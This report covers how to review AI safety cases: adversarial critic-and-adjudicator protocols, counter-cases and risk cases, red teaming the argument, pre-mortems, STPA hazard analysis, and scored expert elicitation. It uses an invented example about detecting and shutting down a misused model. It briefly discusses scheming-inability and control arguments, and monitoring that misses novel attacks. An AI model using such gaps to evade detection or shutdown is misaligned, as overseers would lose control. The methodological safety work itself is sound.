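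The author now claims detection within 3 days. Revising the safety case takes 5 days and the shutdown takes 1, which would make 9 in total, so the author also cuts the revision to 3 days to bring the total down to 7. The critic then objects that the colleagues staged attacks they already knew about, so the exercise provides little evidence about new types. The adjudicator rules the objection undecided, because the author can't stage an attack that nobody has thought of and the critic can't show that such an attack would go unnoticed. This leaves the 3-day claim, the 7-day claim and the top-level claim unsupported. The adjudicator also records that more exercises of the same kind would not help. The author needs a different argument, for example that other systems could absorb the damage from an attack that monitoring misses.

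The second dispute is about the shutdown. The author claims that the developer takes the model offline within one day, and cites a successful test of the emergency protocol. The critic accepts the result but denies that the test was representative, because executives might hesitate to switch off a profitable product. The author responds by changing the company's procedures so that the safety officer on duty can switch off the model without asking the executives. In an unannounced test on a holiday weekend, the model is offline in nine hours.

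The critic answers that the executives could take this power away again. The author produces a resolution under which only the board can take it away. The adjudicator refutes the original objection, because the executives no longer make the decision, but upholds a narrower one, that nobody has used the power when real revenue was at stake. The narrower objection can become a residual doubt if the board assesses how likely the officer is to hesitate and how much harm a day's delay could do, and then accepts the risk in writing.

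A single exchange would have missed the main problem in the first dispute. The record would have contained a false claim and its correction, and a reader might have thought that detection was no longer a problem. Further exchanges take time, however, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* leaves open how many rounds a review needs. A second round should take less time than the first, since the critics already know the case.

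### Counter-cases, risk cases and who writes first

In both disputes, the critic attached objections to particular parts of the author's argument. The Goal Structuring Notation, an alternative to the CAE notation, has an extension for this. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explains that critics can add counter-arguments to the diagram, show which part each one challenges, and mark a connection as "defeated". Two members of the team that reviewed Google DeepMind's case annotated its argument in a similar way. When objections are attached to specific parts, the author can see exactly what to repair, and the adjudicator can rule on one point at a time.

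Ruling on objections one at a time can hide the total doubt about a claim. Suppose three independent objections to the 7-day claim each have a 10% chance of being right, and any one of them would make the claim false. An adjudicator might call each one minor, but the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

Critics can avoid this by writing a counter-case, which combines their doubts in one argument with its own evidence. A counter-case against the 7-day claim might cite slow detection, delays between the steps and pressure on the executives to conclude that nobody can rely on the developer to take the model offline in time. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for autonomous systems for the British defence laboratory Dstl, suggest writing counter-cases to find doubts in the first place. Assurance 2.0 also uses counter-cases to try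 to reduce confirmation bias, according to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024). The developer can then attack the counter-case by the same rules, because it too consists of claims, evidence and warrants. The team that wrote the three counter-cases against Google DeepMind's argument expects them to be useful for such exchanges, but did not get to try this.

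Critics who attach objections or write a counter-case usually start from the author's text, in which the author has already decided what counts as harm, how to measure it and which kind of argument to make. In the 7-day example, the author measures harm in dollars. Barrett and colleagues mention in passing that a reviewer could object to this. An attack that disables hospital computers for three days might kill people and still cost far less than $1 billion. This possibility does not make any part of the argument false, so a critic who checks the parts one by one may never think of it.

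Something similar may have happened in the Google DeepMind review. Two of the four significant doubts that nobody followed up were about the developer's choice of argument. One was that the argument ignored how inclined the model is to scheme, and the other was that it was really a control argument. The team may have had other reasons for leaving these two aside, but one would expect people to lose track of such doubts when they work through someone else's structure.

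The critics can instead write their own account of how the system could cause a catastrophe, which Clymer and colleagues call a "risk case". (Anthropic's risk reports are different because the developer writes them.) Clymer and colleagues start from Leveson's point that safety arguments often leave out important considerations and evaluators may not notice what is missing. They also cite Charles Haddon-Cave, who analysed the crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft and wanted to replace safety cases with risk cases so that evaluators would concentrate on possible failures.

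Clymer and colleagues want regulators to review a risk case alongside the safety case, a more moderate proposal than Haddon-Cave's. This would effectively put the AI system "on trial". A competent group of outside experts would write the risk case. Ideally, several rounds of replies and an in-person meeting would follow, and the evaluators would then decide based on both documents. The proposal is modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees, which consist of outside experts, often meet in public and take a formal vote. Clymer and colleagues also want at least as much expert effort to go into the risk case as into the safety case, and suggest that regulators fund organisations to do this work.

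A further step, which their proposal does not call for, would be to have the critics write first. They would publish a list of ways the system could cause harm, and the developer would have to answer each one. In the cyber example, the critics might begin with the hospital attack, and the developer could no longer leave deaths out of the argument. The drawback is that the critics would decide what the argument covers, and they know less about the system than the developer does. They might fill most of their list with dramatic scenarios that the developer has already made impossible, and the developer would use up its time answering them.

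A sensible compromise is for both sides to write independently, without seeing the other's framing, and then exchange documents. The adjudicator can then focus on where the documents differ. If the developer argues about money and the critics describe a scenario about hospitals, someone has to decide which harms the safety case covers before anyone argues about the 7 days. This takes more work than attaching objections to a finished case, so a small review might do it only for the main claim and the scope.

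### Does answering an objection raise confidence?

After an author answers an objection, reviewers have to judge how good the answer is. Eliminative argumentation is based on the idea that people become more confident in a claim by finding reasons to doubt it and removing them. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) lists five components of the method: claims, evidence, inference rules, defeaters and argument terminators. An inference rule links a claim to what supports it, much as a warrant does. A terminator ends a line of argument. For example, the "Is OK" terminator marks an inference rule that nobody can undercut because its conclusion is equivalent to its premise.

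An author answers a defeater with a new claim, which may have defeaters of its own, and repeats this until every line of argument ends in a terminator. In the shutdown dispute, the claim that the safety officer can act alone answered the first objection but led to a new one, that executives could withdraw this power.

Researchers disagree about how successfully answering a doubt affects confidence in the argument. According to the 2024 paper on GPT-4 Turbo, eliminating doubts increases confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues say that in the common qualitative approach, confidence effectively returns to where it was once reviewers judge that the defeaters are no longer significant. They call the question very much a research topic, and Barrett and colleagues also leave it open.

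Both views can be right. Suppose there is a 20% chance that executives would delay. If they would, the chance that the model goes offline within a day is 10%; otherwise it is 90%. The overall probability is then 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 74%.

| | Before the objection | After the objection | After refuting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author who had never thought of the delay | 90% | 74% | 90% |
| Author who had already allowed for it | 74% | 74% | 90% |

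Refuting the objection returns the first author's confidence to its original level but raises the second author's above it, because only the second author's original figure already included the doubt. Reviewers can tell whether a figure includes a doubt by asking the author for the figure, and the doubts behind it, before showing the author any objections.

Answering objections can also give evidence about objections that nobody has raised. If able critics with good access search for a month and the author can answer everything they find, there are probably fewer serious flaws left than the reviewers feared. The strength of that evidence depends on who searched and how hard, and a count of answered objections is a poor substitute for knowing this. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes one such count, which Goodenough and colleagues proposed and called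 Baconian probability. They write 2|3 if the author has resolved two of three defeaters. Confidence is supposed to rise as the author resolves more of them, but the measure doesn't specify by how much.

The count is easy to manipulate. An author with a score of 2|3 and one serious unanswered objection can add seven trivial ones, answer them all and report 9|10 without addressing the serious one. *Defeater Cards* warns about "confidence-inflating" defeaters, and these trivial objections seem to fit that description. A reviewer should therefore look at the unresolved objections first and give little weight to the total.

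### What experiments show about assigned critics

Psychologists and management researchers have tested two ways of building disagreement into a group. In devil's advocacy, someone has the job of attacking a proposal, while in dialectical inquiry the critic also has to present an alternative. Richard Cosier considers the alternative the fundamental difference between the two, and suggests that groups might benefit as much without it. A critic who argues that a safety case fails is acting as a devil's advocate, and would come closer to dialectical inquiry by also proposing, say, that the developer release the model to a few hundred customers first.

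Charles Schwenk pooled the early experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis. A later paper by Joseph Valacich and Schwenk, on groups that meet in person or work by computer, summarises past research as showing that groups using either technique perform better than groups that rely on expert advice without any built-in conflict. This is an encouraging sign that either technique would be better than accepting a safety case without challenge.

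The evidence is less clear on which technique is better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task and assigned each group one of the two techniques. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans. For a safety case, better assumptions are probably worth the delay, since unstated warrants are a common weakness. But the researchers also divided the groups by their members' style of thinking, which left only about six groups for each combination of technique and thinking style. Schweiger and colleagues note that much of the earlier research comparing the techniques used a laboratory task in which people learn to predict something from several clues, and that the order in which participants saw the material may have affected the results.

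The psychologist Charlan Nemeth asked whether it matters if the critic is sincere. She describes two experiments in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018). In the first, participants in groups of four, separated by partitions, exchanged messages by computer to agree on compensation for an injured person. They could choose among eight ranges, from "$1 to $75,000" up to "over $525,000". Everyone initially favored an amount below $150,000.

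The messages each participant received were scripted. Two of the other three members appeared to agree with the participant. Depending on the condition, the third also agreed, sincerely argued for a high amount, or argued for it because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere and the assigned critic used identical arguments. Afterwards, participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the sincere critic considered both sides, while those who had faced the assigned critic had more thoughts supporting their original position.

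In the second experiment, published in 2001, groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds. An accomplice typed the same scripted comments in four conditions:

| Condition | What participants knew about the critic |
|---|---|
| Sincere critic | She believed what she wrote, and nobody had asked her to argue it. |
| Assigned critic, agreeing | She believed what she wrote, but the experimenter had asked her to argue it. |
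| Assigned critic, disagreeing | She believed the opposite of what she wrote. |
| Assigned critic, unknown | They did not know what she believed. |

Only the sincere critic led participants to come up with more solutions, and more creative ones. The assigned critic's beliefs made no difference. In the first two rows, the critic's beliefs and words were the same, and participants knew it. The only difference was that in one of them the experimenter had asked her to play the part. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with a critic who is playing a role, partly because they can't change that person's mind.

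These results fit with the earlier research if an assigned critic is better than none but worse than a sincere one. Nemeth's article doesn't show how much worse, because it gives the direction of the differences but not their size. Her experiments also measured thoughts and solutions, not whether groups found more mistakes in an argument. Authors who have to answer every objection in writing may engage with an assigned critic more than her participants did. Still, the findings suggest that when the organisation appoints internal challengers in the third stage, it would do better to choose people who already doubt the case and let them argue those doubts. If it gives the job to whoever is free, the authors may become more convinced that they were right.

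### Do opposite biases cancel out?

The trial analogy depends on the two sides' biases cancelling out. This works fairly well for finding evidence. If the developer looks for signs that monitoring is fast and the critic looks for attacks that went unnoticed, the adjudicator sees more evidence than either would have found alone, even if one side is more biased than the other.

Judging the evidence is harder. Suppose the true chance that the developer misses the 7-day limit is 10%, the author says 2% and the critic says 40%. The average is 21%, about twice the true figure. Opposite errors cancel in an average only if they are the same size, which nobody can check without knowing the true chance. Arguing against a case can also change how people read its evidence, as it did with two of the stealth tests in the Google DeepMind review. A critic's figures are therefore poor input for an average,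 even if the objections are good.

Nemeth's first experiment suggests that adding an assigned critic may strengthen the bias the critic was supposed to correct, if it makes people think of more reasons why they are right. The missile defence review that Barrett and colleagues cite in support of their method is not much evidence that the biases cancel out, because a neutral reviewer would also have had no strong inclination to confirm that the system was safe.

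Some biases also affect the author and the critic in the same way. Barrett and colleagues' checklist includes the tendency to focus on whatever comes to mind most easily and to trust well-known experts. If the author and the critic have read the same papers and worry about the same famous attacks, neither will mention an unusual one. One item on the checklist is for authors to include at least one threat that nobody discusses in the literature. An organiser can ask critics to do the same, and can recruit some of them from outside AI safety, such as people who have handled cyberattacks on hospitals.

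An adjudicator can therefore use the critics mainly as a source of objections and evidence, but should get probabilities from people who have not argued for either side. The adjudicator should also be independent of both sides, with enough technical knowledge to notice when the weaker argument is presented better.

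## Red teaming the argument

A written protocol is used to settle objections only after a critic has raised them. Red teaming the argument is an organised search for objections, using methods that help people find more than the first ones they think of.

People who red team the argument check whether the evidence in a safety case supports its conclusion. Most AI red teams instead try to make a model do something harmful, and the developer uses the results as evidence in the safety case. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace red teaming from Prussian war games of the early nineteenth century, in which red pieces stood for the enemy, through cybersecurity to AI. They argue that it began as a way of questioning plans, and that AI companies have narrowed it to finding flaws in a finished model.

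### How a case can pass one test and fail the other

The cyber misuse template behind the 7-day example has another branch, about known types of attack. The claim there is that the model would not help attackers "in any realistic setting even absent safeguards". Suppose testers make 400 attempts (an invented figure) to get help with a cyberattack from the version the developer plans to release. Every attempt fails, so the model passes its red teaming.

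The argument fails, however, because the testers worked on a version of the model with safeguards. The developer had trained it to refuse such requests and had added filters. The 400 failures are evidence that the safeguards work, but the claim is about what the model could do without them. The developer can repeat the tests without the safeguards, or turn the branch into a control argument and defend the safeguards.

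Even for a control argument, 400 failed attacks are limited evidence. If one attack in 200 succeeded, testers would see no success in 400 independent attacks about 13% of the time (0.995⁴⁰⁰). At that rate, attackers who made 100,000 attempts would succeed about 500 times.

A flawed argument doesn't show that the model is dangerous. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a 2014 message to a system-safety mailing list, points out that safety cases in general can have seriously flawed arguments even when the systems turn out to be acceptably safe. Reviewers also can't find every flaw in a model by reading about it, so a developer needs to red team both the argument and the model.

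### The pre-mortem

A pre-mortem starts from an assumed failure, which the participants then explain. Majumdar and colleagues would hold one before development even begins. A session on the 7-day claim could go like this:

1. The facilitator sends everyone the argument and its scope a day ahead. The group includes people who run the system, not just those who wrote the case.
2. The facilitator reads out the failure: "It is a year from now. Criminals have used our model for a new type of attack, and we took 16 days to switch it off. Our safety case said 7."
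3. Everyone writes alone and in silence for ten minutes. Each reason should be a chain of events, not a label such as "poor communication".
4. Participants take turns to read out one reason each until nobody has any left. The facilitator writes them down and allows no debate. If senior managers are present, the facilitator collects the notes and reads them out without names.
5. The group matches each reason to the claim, evidence or warrant it attacks, and records it as a defeater. Reasons that match nothing go on a separate list, because the case may have left something out.

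Pre-mortems are good for finding practical problems that people know about but have not written down. An engineer might write that the only person who reads the attack reports is away every August. Logical slips are harder to find this way because participants explain the failure through events. Participants also explain only the failure they were given. A group that hears about a late shutdown probably won't think of patients who died within the 7 days, so the facilitator should run another round with a different failure.

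The 30% figure often quoted for pre-mortems does not measure how many real flaws they will find. Advocates say that imagining a failure in this way makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes, a figure popularised by Gary Klein, the psychologist who developed the pre-mortem. Writers usually trace it to a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington on "prospective hindsight", in which people explain a future event as if it had already happened. The researchers examined how many reasons people gave and what kind, but not whether the reasons were correct.

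Mitchell and colleagues also found that whether people took the outcome as certain mattered more than whether they placed it in the past or the future. Barrett and colleagues suggest asking, "If our safety case failed, what would be the most likely reason why?" A facilitator would probably do better to drop the "if", because it makes the failure sound uncertain, and to ask for several reasons.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) compared the pre-mortem with other ways of criticising a plan, such as listing its pros and cons. Their participants assessed a plan for handling a flu epidemic, and those who did a pre-mortem lost the most confidence in it. This is useful if the people who wrote a safety case are overconfident, but people can also lose confidence in a good plan. The study did not test the method on safety cases.

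### The defeater checklist

Barrett and colleagues offer a checklist of 19 questions in four groups, written for cyber misuse. The examples below are close to theirs:

| Group | Questions | What a reviewer might find |
|---|---|---|
| Fallacious reasoning | 4 | The authors cite a test to show that the model lacks an ability, but whoever designed the test assumed that AI systems lack it. |
| Uncertainty about the future | 6 | The case covers organised criminals but not insiders. |
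| Incompleteness | 3 | The case relies on an assumption that contradicts the safety case for the surrounding infrastructure. |
| Cognitive biases | 6 | The authors rejected a new test as too unreliable, although it is no less reliable than the popular ones they used. |

The questions about fallacies are the most useful to an outsider, who can answer them from the text alone. One is about equivocation, or using a word in two senses. In Barrett and colleagues' example, "uplift" has a stricter meaning near the top of the argument than further down. Tests might then rule out only a large amount of help to attackers, while the main claim is that the AI gives them none. A reviewer who asked the same question would also find the two meanings of "7 days".

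Some of the questions about the future are much weaker. One asks whether the authors have acknowledged that some risks are inherently unpredictable, and they can truthfully say yes without having found anything. A red team should therefore ask the authors to show where the case deals with each question, rather than accept a ticked box. Experts in a survey that Barrett and colleagues cite warned that safety cases could become a "box-checking exercise" without thorough outside evaluation, and a checklist can easily increase that risk.

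A checklist helps reviewers remember familiar kinds of mistakes but is less helpful for finding new ones. It also doesn't guide them through a sequence of events in which each step looks harmless.

### Tracing how harm could happen

The Google DeepMind reviewers brainstormed their risk pathways. Safety engineers have more systematic methods, known as hazard analysis. One of them, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), comes from the chemical industry. The team describes what should happen at each step and combines this with a fixed set of guide words. Suppose the step is "monitoring staff report a new attack to the safety team":

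| Guide word | What could happen instead |
|---|---|
| No | Nobody sends a report. |
| More | So many reports arrive that the safety team cannot read them all. |
| Part of | The report does not say which model the attacker used. |
| Late | The report waits until after a holiday weekend. |
| Other than | The report goes to the press office. |

The team then looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation, and for anything that would prevent it. HAZOP works well for departures from a plan but is less good at showing that the plan itself is unsafe.

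NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in an accident of this kind, in which the landing legs and the software both worked as specified. Leveson (2019) explains in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* that the legs produced a spurious signal when they unfolded, as engineers knew they would. The software mistook the signal for a landing and shut down the engines. The spacecraft was still 40 metres above the surface, according to slides published by the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE).

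Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find such accidents. Analysts treat a system as a set of control loops, in which people or machines give commands and receive feedback. The US Missile Defense Agency used a version of it to review the country's ballistic missile defences. Pereira, Lee and Howard (2006), in *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment*, describe the steps:

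1. Review the list of hazards and check that the system has a safety requirement for each.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and what feedback they get.
3. For each command, ask whether it could cause a hazard if it is missing, wrong, badly timed or stopped too soon.
4. Find out from documents and staff whether this could really happen, and recommend a fix.

### One pathway worked through

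The shutdown in the 7-day example shows how this applies to an AI safety case. The details are invented. The hazard is that attackers can still use the model after the 7 days. A safety officer can order a shutdown, software carries it out, and a status page shows the officer whether the model is offline.

The order could be missing because the officer never hears of the attack, wrong because the officer names an old version of the model, or late because the officer waits for a meeting. It could also stop having an effect too soon, if the model comes back online before anyone has dealt with the attack. The analysts investigate this last possibility and find that the developer's recovery software restarts any service that stops, so that customers don't lose access.

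The sequence could then be:

- **Day 6, 9:00.** The officer orders the shutdown. The model stops, and the status page changes to "offline".
- **Day 6, 9:12.** The recovery software starts the model again on other servers. The status page still says "offline", because it records whether the order went through, not whether the model is answering.
- **Day 9.** A customer happens to mention that the model is working.

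Every part did what its designers intended. The developer did take the model offline within one day, as the sub-claim stated, but it stayed offline for only twelve minutes. The sub-claim should have been that the model goes offline and stays offline until an authorised person restarts it.

The analysts also learn that engineers had paused the recovery software during the emergency test to avoid confusing customers. This is an undercutting defeater, because the successful test was not representative. The developer can have the shutdown order block automatic recovery, make the status page count answered requests, and repeat the test with the recovery software running. Someone should check a day later that the model is still offline.

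Pereira and colleagues consider an analysis complete when the team has examined every command. This is a useful stopping point, but it depends on the diagram, and a team that had left the recovery software off its diagram could have missed this pathway. STPA also starts from a list of hazards, and Pereira and colleagues did not expect to discover new ones late in a project. If the list omits deaths in hospitals, the analysts have little reason to look for ways such deaths could happen.

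According to the *STPA Handbook*, STPA has found every scenario that older methods found, and many more, in all the comparisons made so far. Since this is the method's own handbook, it would be good for people with no stake in the result to repeat the comparisons. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects whose earlier discovery would likely have prevented at least four major incidents. This suggests that a small team can do useful work with STPA, but the claim about prevented incidents is a judgement made in hindsight, and the engineers may have contributed as much to the result as the method did.

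### The missile defence review

Barrett and colleagues take their example of outsiders finding a risk of inadvertent launch from Leveson's *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Pereira and colleagues probably describe the same review, and their account makes the example less clear-cut.

The agency called its review "non-advocate", meaning that the reviewers did not have to argue for the system. But not all of them were outsiders, since Pereira was the missile defence system's own safety officer. Lee and Howard worked for an engineering company.

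Pereira and colleagues illustrate the method with a fictional interceptor. Its operators choose when the system stops treating a radar track as active. If they deselect every option, old tracks stay active indefinitely, and an accidental command could then enable a launch with no enemy missile in the sky. The specification required only an active track, and the analysts had to interview the developers to learn what made a track active, which the Google DeepMind reviewers had no opportunity to do.

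In the real review, the analysts used worksheets to go through every command, so their method could explain the discovery as well as their mindset does. An enthusiastic supporter of the system might have found the problem with the same worksheets. The example is therefore better evidence for a systematic search by people who don't have to defend the system than for outsiders as such.

### Do AI safety cases ignore safety engineering?

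Hazard analysis is routine in the industries that invented safety cases. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, complain that researchers writing about AI safety cases have adopted the term but neglected much of the practice behind it. They have three main criticisms.

The most important problem is that AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to deploy. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash in tests. AI researchers, by contrast, tend to argue that a finished model is safe because tests revealed no dangerous behaviour. Feakins and colleagues want the safety case to begin with development and continue until the system is retired.

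They also find the treatment of hazards inconsistent. A model trained towards the wrong goal might be a hazard in itself, or only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage, and nobody has settled who decides. Finally, they say some authors go directly from a claim to evidence without an argument, citing the cyber template's claim that the model poses no risk of new types of attack. The 7-day argument that Barrett and colleagues added fills part of this gap.

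Feakins and colleagues also object to risk cases, and point out that the British Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected the idea. That rejection is a good reason to study the Ministry's objections, but it does not show that a risk case would fail if used alongside a safety case.

Some of the criticised work contains a partial answer. Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss earlier stages of development, and Clymer and colleagues say that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about training. OpenAI's guidelines go further by covering training itself, but they leave out deployment. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues respond that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development.

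The dispute also concerns what critics may assume about safety cases. In an earlier paper, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins rejected as false the objection that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. In the 2026 criticism, Habli and other co-authors say that AI researchers often do something close to this. Both claims can be true, so evidence that safety cases help in aviation may not apply to AI.

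AI developers could reply that they cannot design a model the way engineers design an aircraft. Many of a model's abilities only become apparent through testing. Feakins and colleagues accept that some engineering methods, such as mathematical proof, will probably struggle with such systems. But this reply doesn't apply to shutdown orders, status pages and the people who use them. Developers can analyse these with existing methods and have little excuse not to.

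### Common failures of red teaming

A red team's scope may be too narrow. Majumdar and colleagues report that many AI red teams examine the model and neglect the system around it, that most testing is in English, and that most experts fail to consider insiders. A review of the safety argument is also too narrow if the developer gives the red team only the branch about test results. The team should publish a list of which claims it examined and which it did not, so that nobody mistakes a review of one branch for a review of the whole case.

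Sometimes nobody has to respond to a red team's findings. Majumdar and colleagues call red teaming "performative" if the organisation doesn't track problems, rank them by risk, fix them and check that the fixes cause no new ones. They add that an organisation need not address every risk, but for a safety case this is too lenient unless someone with the authority to do so accepts the remaining risks. Safety engineers track these risks in a hazard log, and Feakins and colleagues describe a "risk owner" who decides whether to accept a remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. In the shutdown example, the log would record the person responsible for the recovery software, the deadline for changing it and the result of the repeated test.

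Some findings are too sensitive to publish. The missile defence paper uses a fictional interceptor, so readers can learn the method but not which faults the real system had or whether anyone fixed them. An AI developer can withhold the details of a finding and still publish which claim it affects, how serious it is and whether the problem remains. The adjudicator should see everything and check that the public summary is accurate. The organiser should get the developer to agree to this before the red team starts, because the developer will have less reason to agree once it has seen the findings.

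## Asking experts for probabilities and scoring their answers

A red team can learn from documents and staff that recovery software will restart a model after a shutdown, but it can't establish that way whether executives would really switch off a profitable product within a day. Reviewers who need an answer to such a question can ask experts for a probability.

"Scored" expert elicitation can mean that experts rate how likely each defeater is to be right and how much damage it would do to the case. It can also mean that the organisers score the experts by asking them questions with known answers. A panel can rate thirty defeaters from 1 to 5 without anyone checking how good its members are at it, so a review that reports scores should say whether they are for the defeaters or the experts.

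Barrett and colleagues want probabilities in safety cases so that developers can see which doubts matter most and when they have done enough work. They also distinguish the probability stated in a claim from the confidence we should have in that claim. If a weather forecaster predicts sun, and such predictions have been wrong one time in 20, we can be 95% confident in the forecast. If the forecast is "a 70% chance of sun", our confidence in it is a second probability, separate from the 70%. Similarly, a safety case may claim that the chance of more than $1 billion of damage is at most 1%, and a reviewer may be 90% confident in the argument for that claim. An organiser who asks "How likely is it that the system is safe?" will get answers that mix the two.

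### Turning a doubt into a question

Take the doubt "the emergency protocol will not be followed under pressure". An expert who puts this at 20% might mean that the company will fail in one emergency out of five. Another might mean that there is a 20% chance that the company would fail every time. "Followed" could mean that somebody started the procedure, or that the model was offline by the deadline. The organiser can remove most of this ambiguity in five steps:

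1. Choose an event that somebody could observe, such as the model still answering customers after 24 hours.
2. Say what counts as pressure, for example daily revenue of at least $5 million.
3. Name the system and the period.
4. Decide which record will settle the answer.
5. Try the question out on one or two experts who will not be on the panel.

The resulting question might be, "Suppose that in 2027 the monitoring team confirms a new type of attack made with this model, on a day when the model earns at least $5 million. What is the probability that the model is still answering customers 24 hours after the safety officer receives the report?" The first sentence tells experts to assume the attack, so their answers don't depend on how likely they think it is. If those conditions aren't met in 2027, nobody can score the answers.

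It is often better to ask for a quantity, in this case the number of hours until the model is offline. Each expert gives three quantiles. An expert who answers 3, 12 and 60 hours sees a 5% chance that it takes less than 3 hours, a 50% chance that it takes less than 12, and a 5% chance that it takes more than 60. The organiser can use these to estimate the chance of missing the 24-hour limit. The answers imply a 45% chance of a time between 12 and 60 hours. If the organiser spreads this evenly over the interval, the part above 24 hours is 0.45 × 36/48, or about 34%, and adding the 5% above 60 hours gives 39%. Spreading it evenly on a logarithmic scale gives a total of about 31%, so the organiser's choice of scale changes the estimate by eight percentage points.

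Quantiles work badly for small whole numbers. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) gives the example of an expert who expects one out of ten coral reefs to become diseased. The only lower number is zero, but a 5% quantile of zero implies a 5% chance of fewer than zero diseased reefs. Counts of failed shutdowns would have the same problem. Hanea and Nane also advise against asking people to use unfamiliar units. An engineer who knows how many hours a shutdown takes should not have to state it as a share of the 24-hour limit.

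A difficult question may need to be split into smaller ones, such as whether the report reaches the officer, whether the executives agree and whether the shutdown works. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) discusses how far to take this. Smaller questions are easier to answer and show where the risk comes from. But experts may each imagine a different course of events, and their combined answers may describe a scenario that makes no sense. The organiser should therefore stop splitting once the experts can answer.

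### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

The experts' answers will differ, so the organiser has to decide beforehand whether they may talk to each other and what happens if they still disagree.

In the Delphi method, each expert gives an estimate and the reasons for it, without needing to meet the others. The organisers send everyone a summary without names, and the experts may then change their estimates. This continues for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, chose the method partly because later rounds let experts resolve disagreements that come only from misunderstanding a definition. Anonymity also makes it harder for a famous participant to dominate, although people may still move towards the group's answer just because it is the group's answer.

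The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi method in which experts do talk to each other. Its name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate":

1. Investigate: each expert studies the question alone and makes a first estimate.
2. Discuss: the experts see all the estimates and talk about why they differ.
3. Estimate: each expert makes a second estimate in private.
4. Aggregate: the organisers combine the second estimates.

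For each question, experts give their lowest plausible value, their highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the two extremes. Organisers ask for all four to reduce overconfidence. Because experts choose their own confidence levels, the organisers usually have to rescale the ranges before averaging them. Suppose an expert's best guess is 12 hours, and they are 70% confident that the truth lies between 6 and 40. To get a 90% range, the organisers can multiply both distances from the best guess by 90/70, which gives roughly 4 to 48 hours.

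The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) also starts with private judgements, but ends with a joint one. A facilitator shows the group each expert's judgement as a curve and leads a discussion of the differences. The group then agrees on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after listening to the discussion, though nobody has to adopt it as a personal opinion. The facilitator reads out some of the distribution's implications, such as a 15% chance that the shutdown takes more than two days, and the group corrects any that seem wrong.

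| Method | How experts exchange views | What happens if they still disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | In writing, without names, through the organisers | The organisers report an average or median, preferably with the spread |
| IDEA | In open discussion between two private estimates | The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically |
| SHELF | In open discussion led by a facilitator | The group has to agree on one distribution |

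IDEA is probably the best default for a safety case. Its discussion step can clear up a technical misunderstanding in minutes, and nobody has to give in to a persistent colleague. SHELF depends more on the facilitator, but it requires the group to think about why its members disagree, which averaging their estimates does not.

With any of these methods, a single number can hide a split in the panel. If half the experts say 5% and the other half say 80%, the average is about 43%, which none of them believes. The split may exist because only half of them know a relevant fact, such as that the executives once overruled a safety officer. The organisers should publish each expert's estimate and reasons, so that the adjudicator can treat such a fact as new evidence.

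### Cooke's classical model

A simple average counts every expert equally. In the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke published in full in 1991, experts answer seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn, as well as the target questions that the review is about. Experts who do better on the seed questions get more weight on the target questions.

Experts normally give the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for every quantity. These divide the possible values into four intervals, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If an expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into the intervals in about these proportions. With 20 seed questions, the intervals should contain about 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers.

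The calibration score measures how far the actual proportions differ from the expected ones. Let *N* be the number of seed questions, *s* the share of true answers that fell into an interval, and *p* the probability of that interval. The calculation has two steps:

- *I* = the sum of *s* × ln(*s*/*p*) over the four intervals
- *T* = 2 × *N* × *I*

The score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom is larger than *T*. Roughly, it answers the question: if this expert were perfectly calibrated, how often would bad luck alone produce a result at least this far off? Three experts with 20 seed questions each might do as follows:

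| Expert | True answers in each interval | *I* | *T* | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.15 | 6.1 | 0.10 |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.51 | 20.4 | 0.0001 |

Expert C's 90% ranges missed the true value 10 times out of 20, which would almost never happen to a well-calibrated person. Expert B missed six times, which is more than the expected two but could be bad luck.

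Small differences in this score mean little. Hanea and Nane compare two experts whose answers to ten seed questions differed only in four medians. One expert got those four medians exactly right but scored 0.39, while the other scored 0.83, because the method counts a true value equal to the median as falling in the lower interval. They recommend using the score to tell good calibration from bad, often with 0.05 as the dividing line. They also note that 20 is the smallest number of questions with which an expert can score 1.

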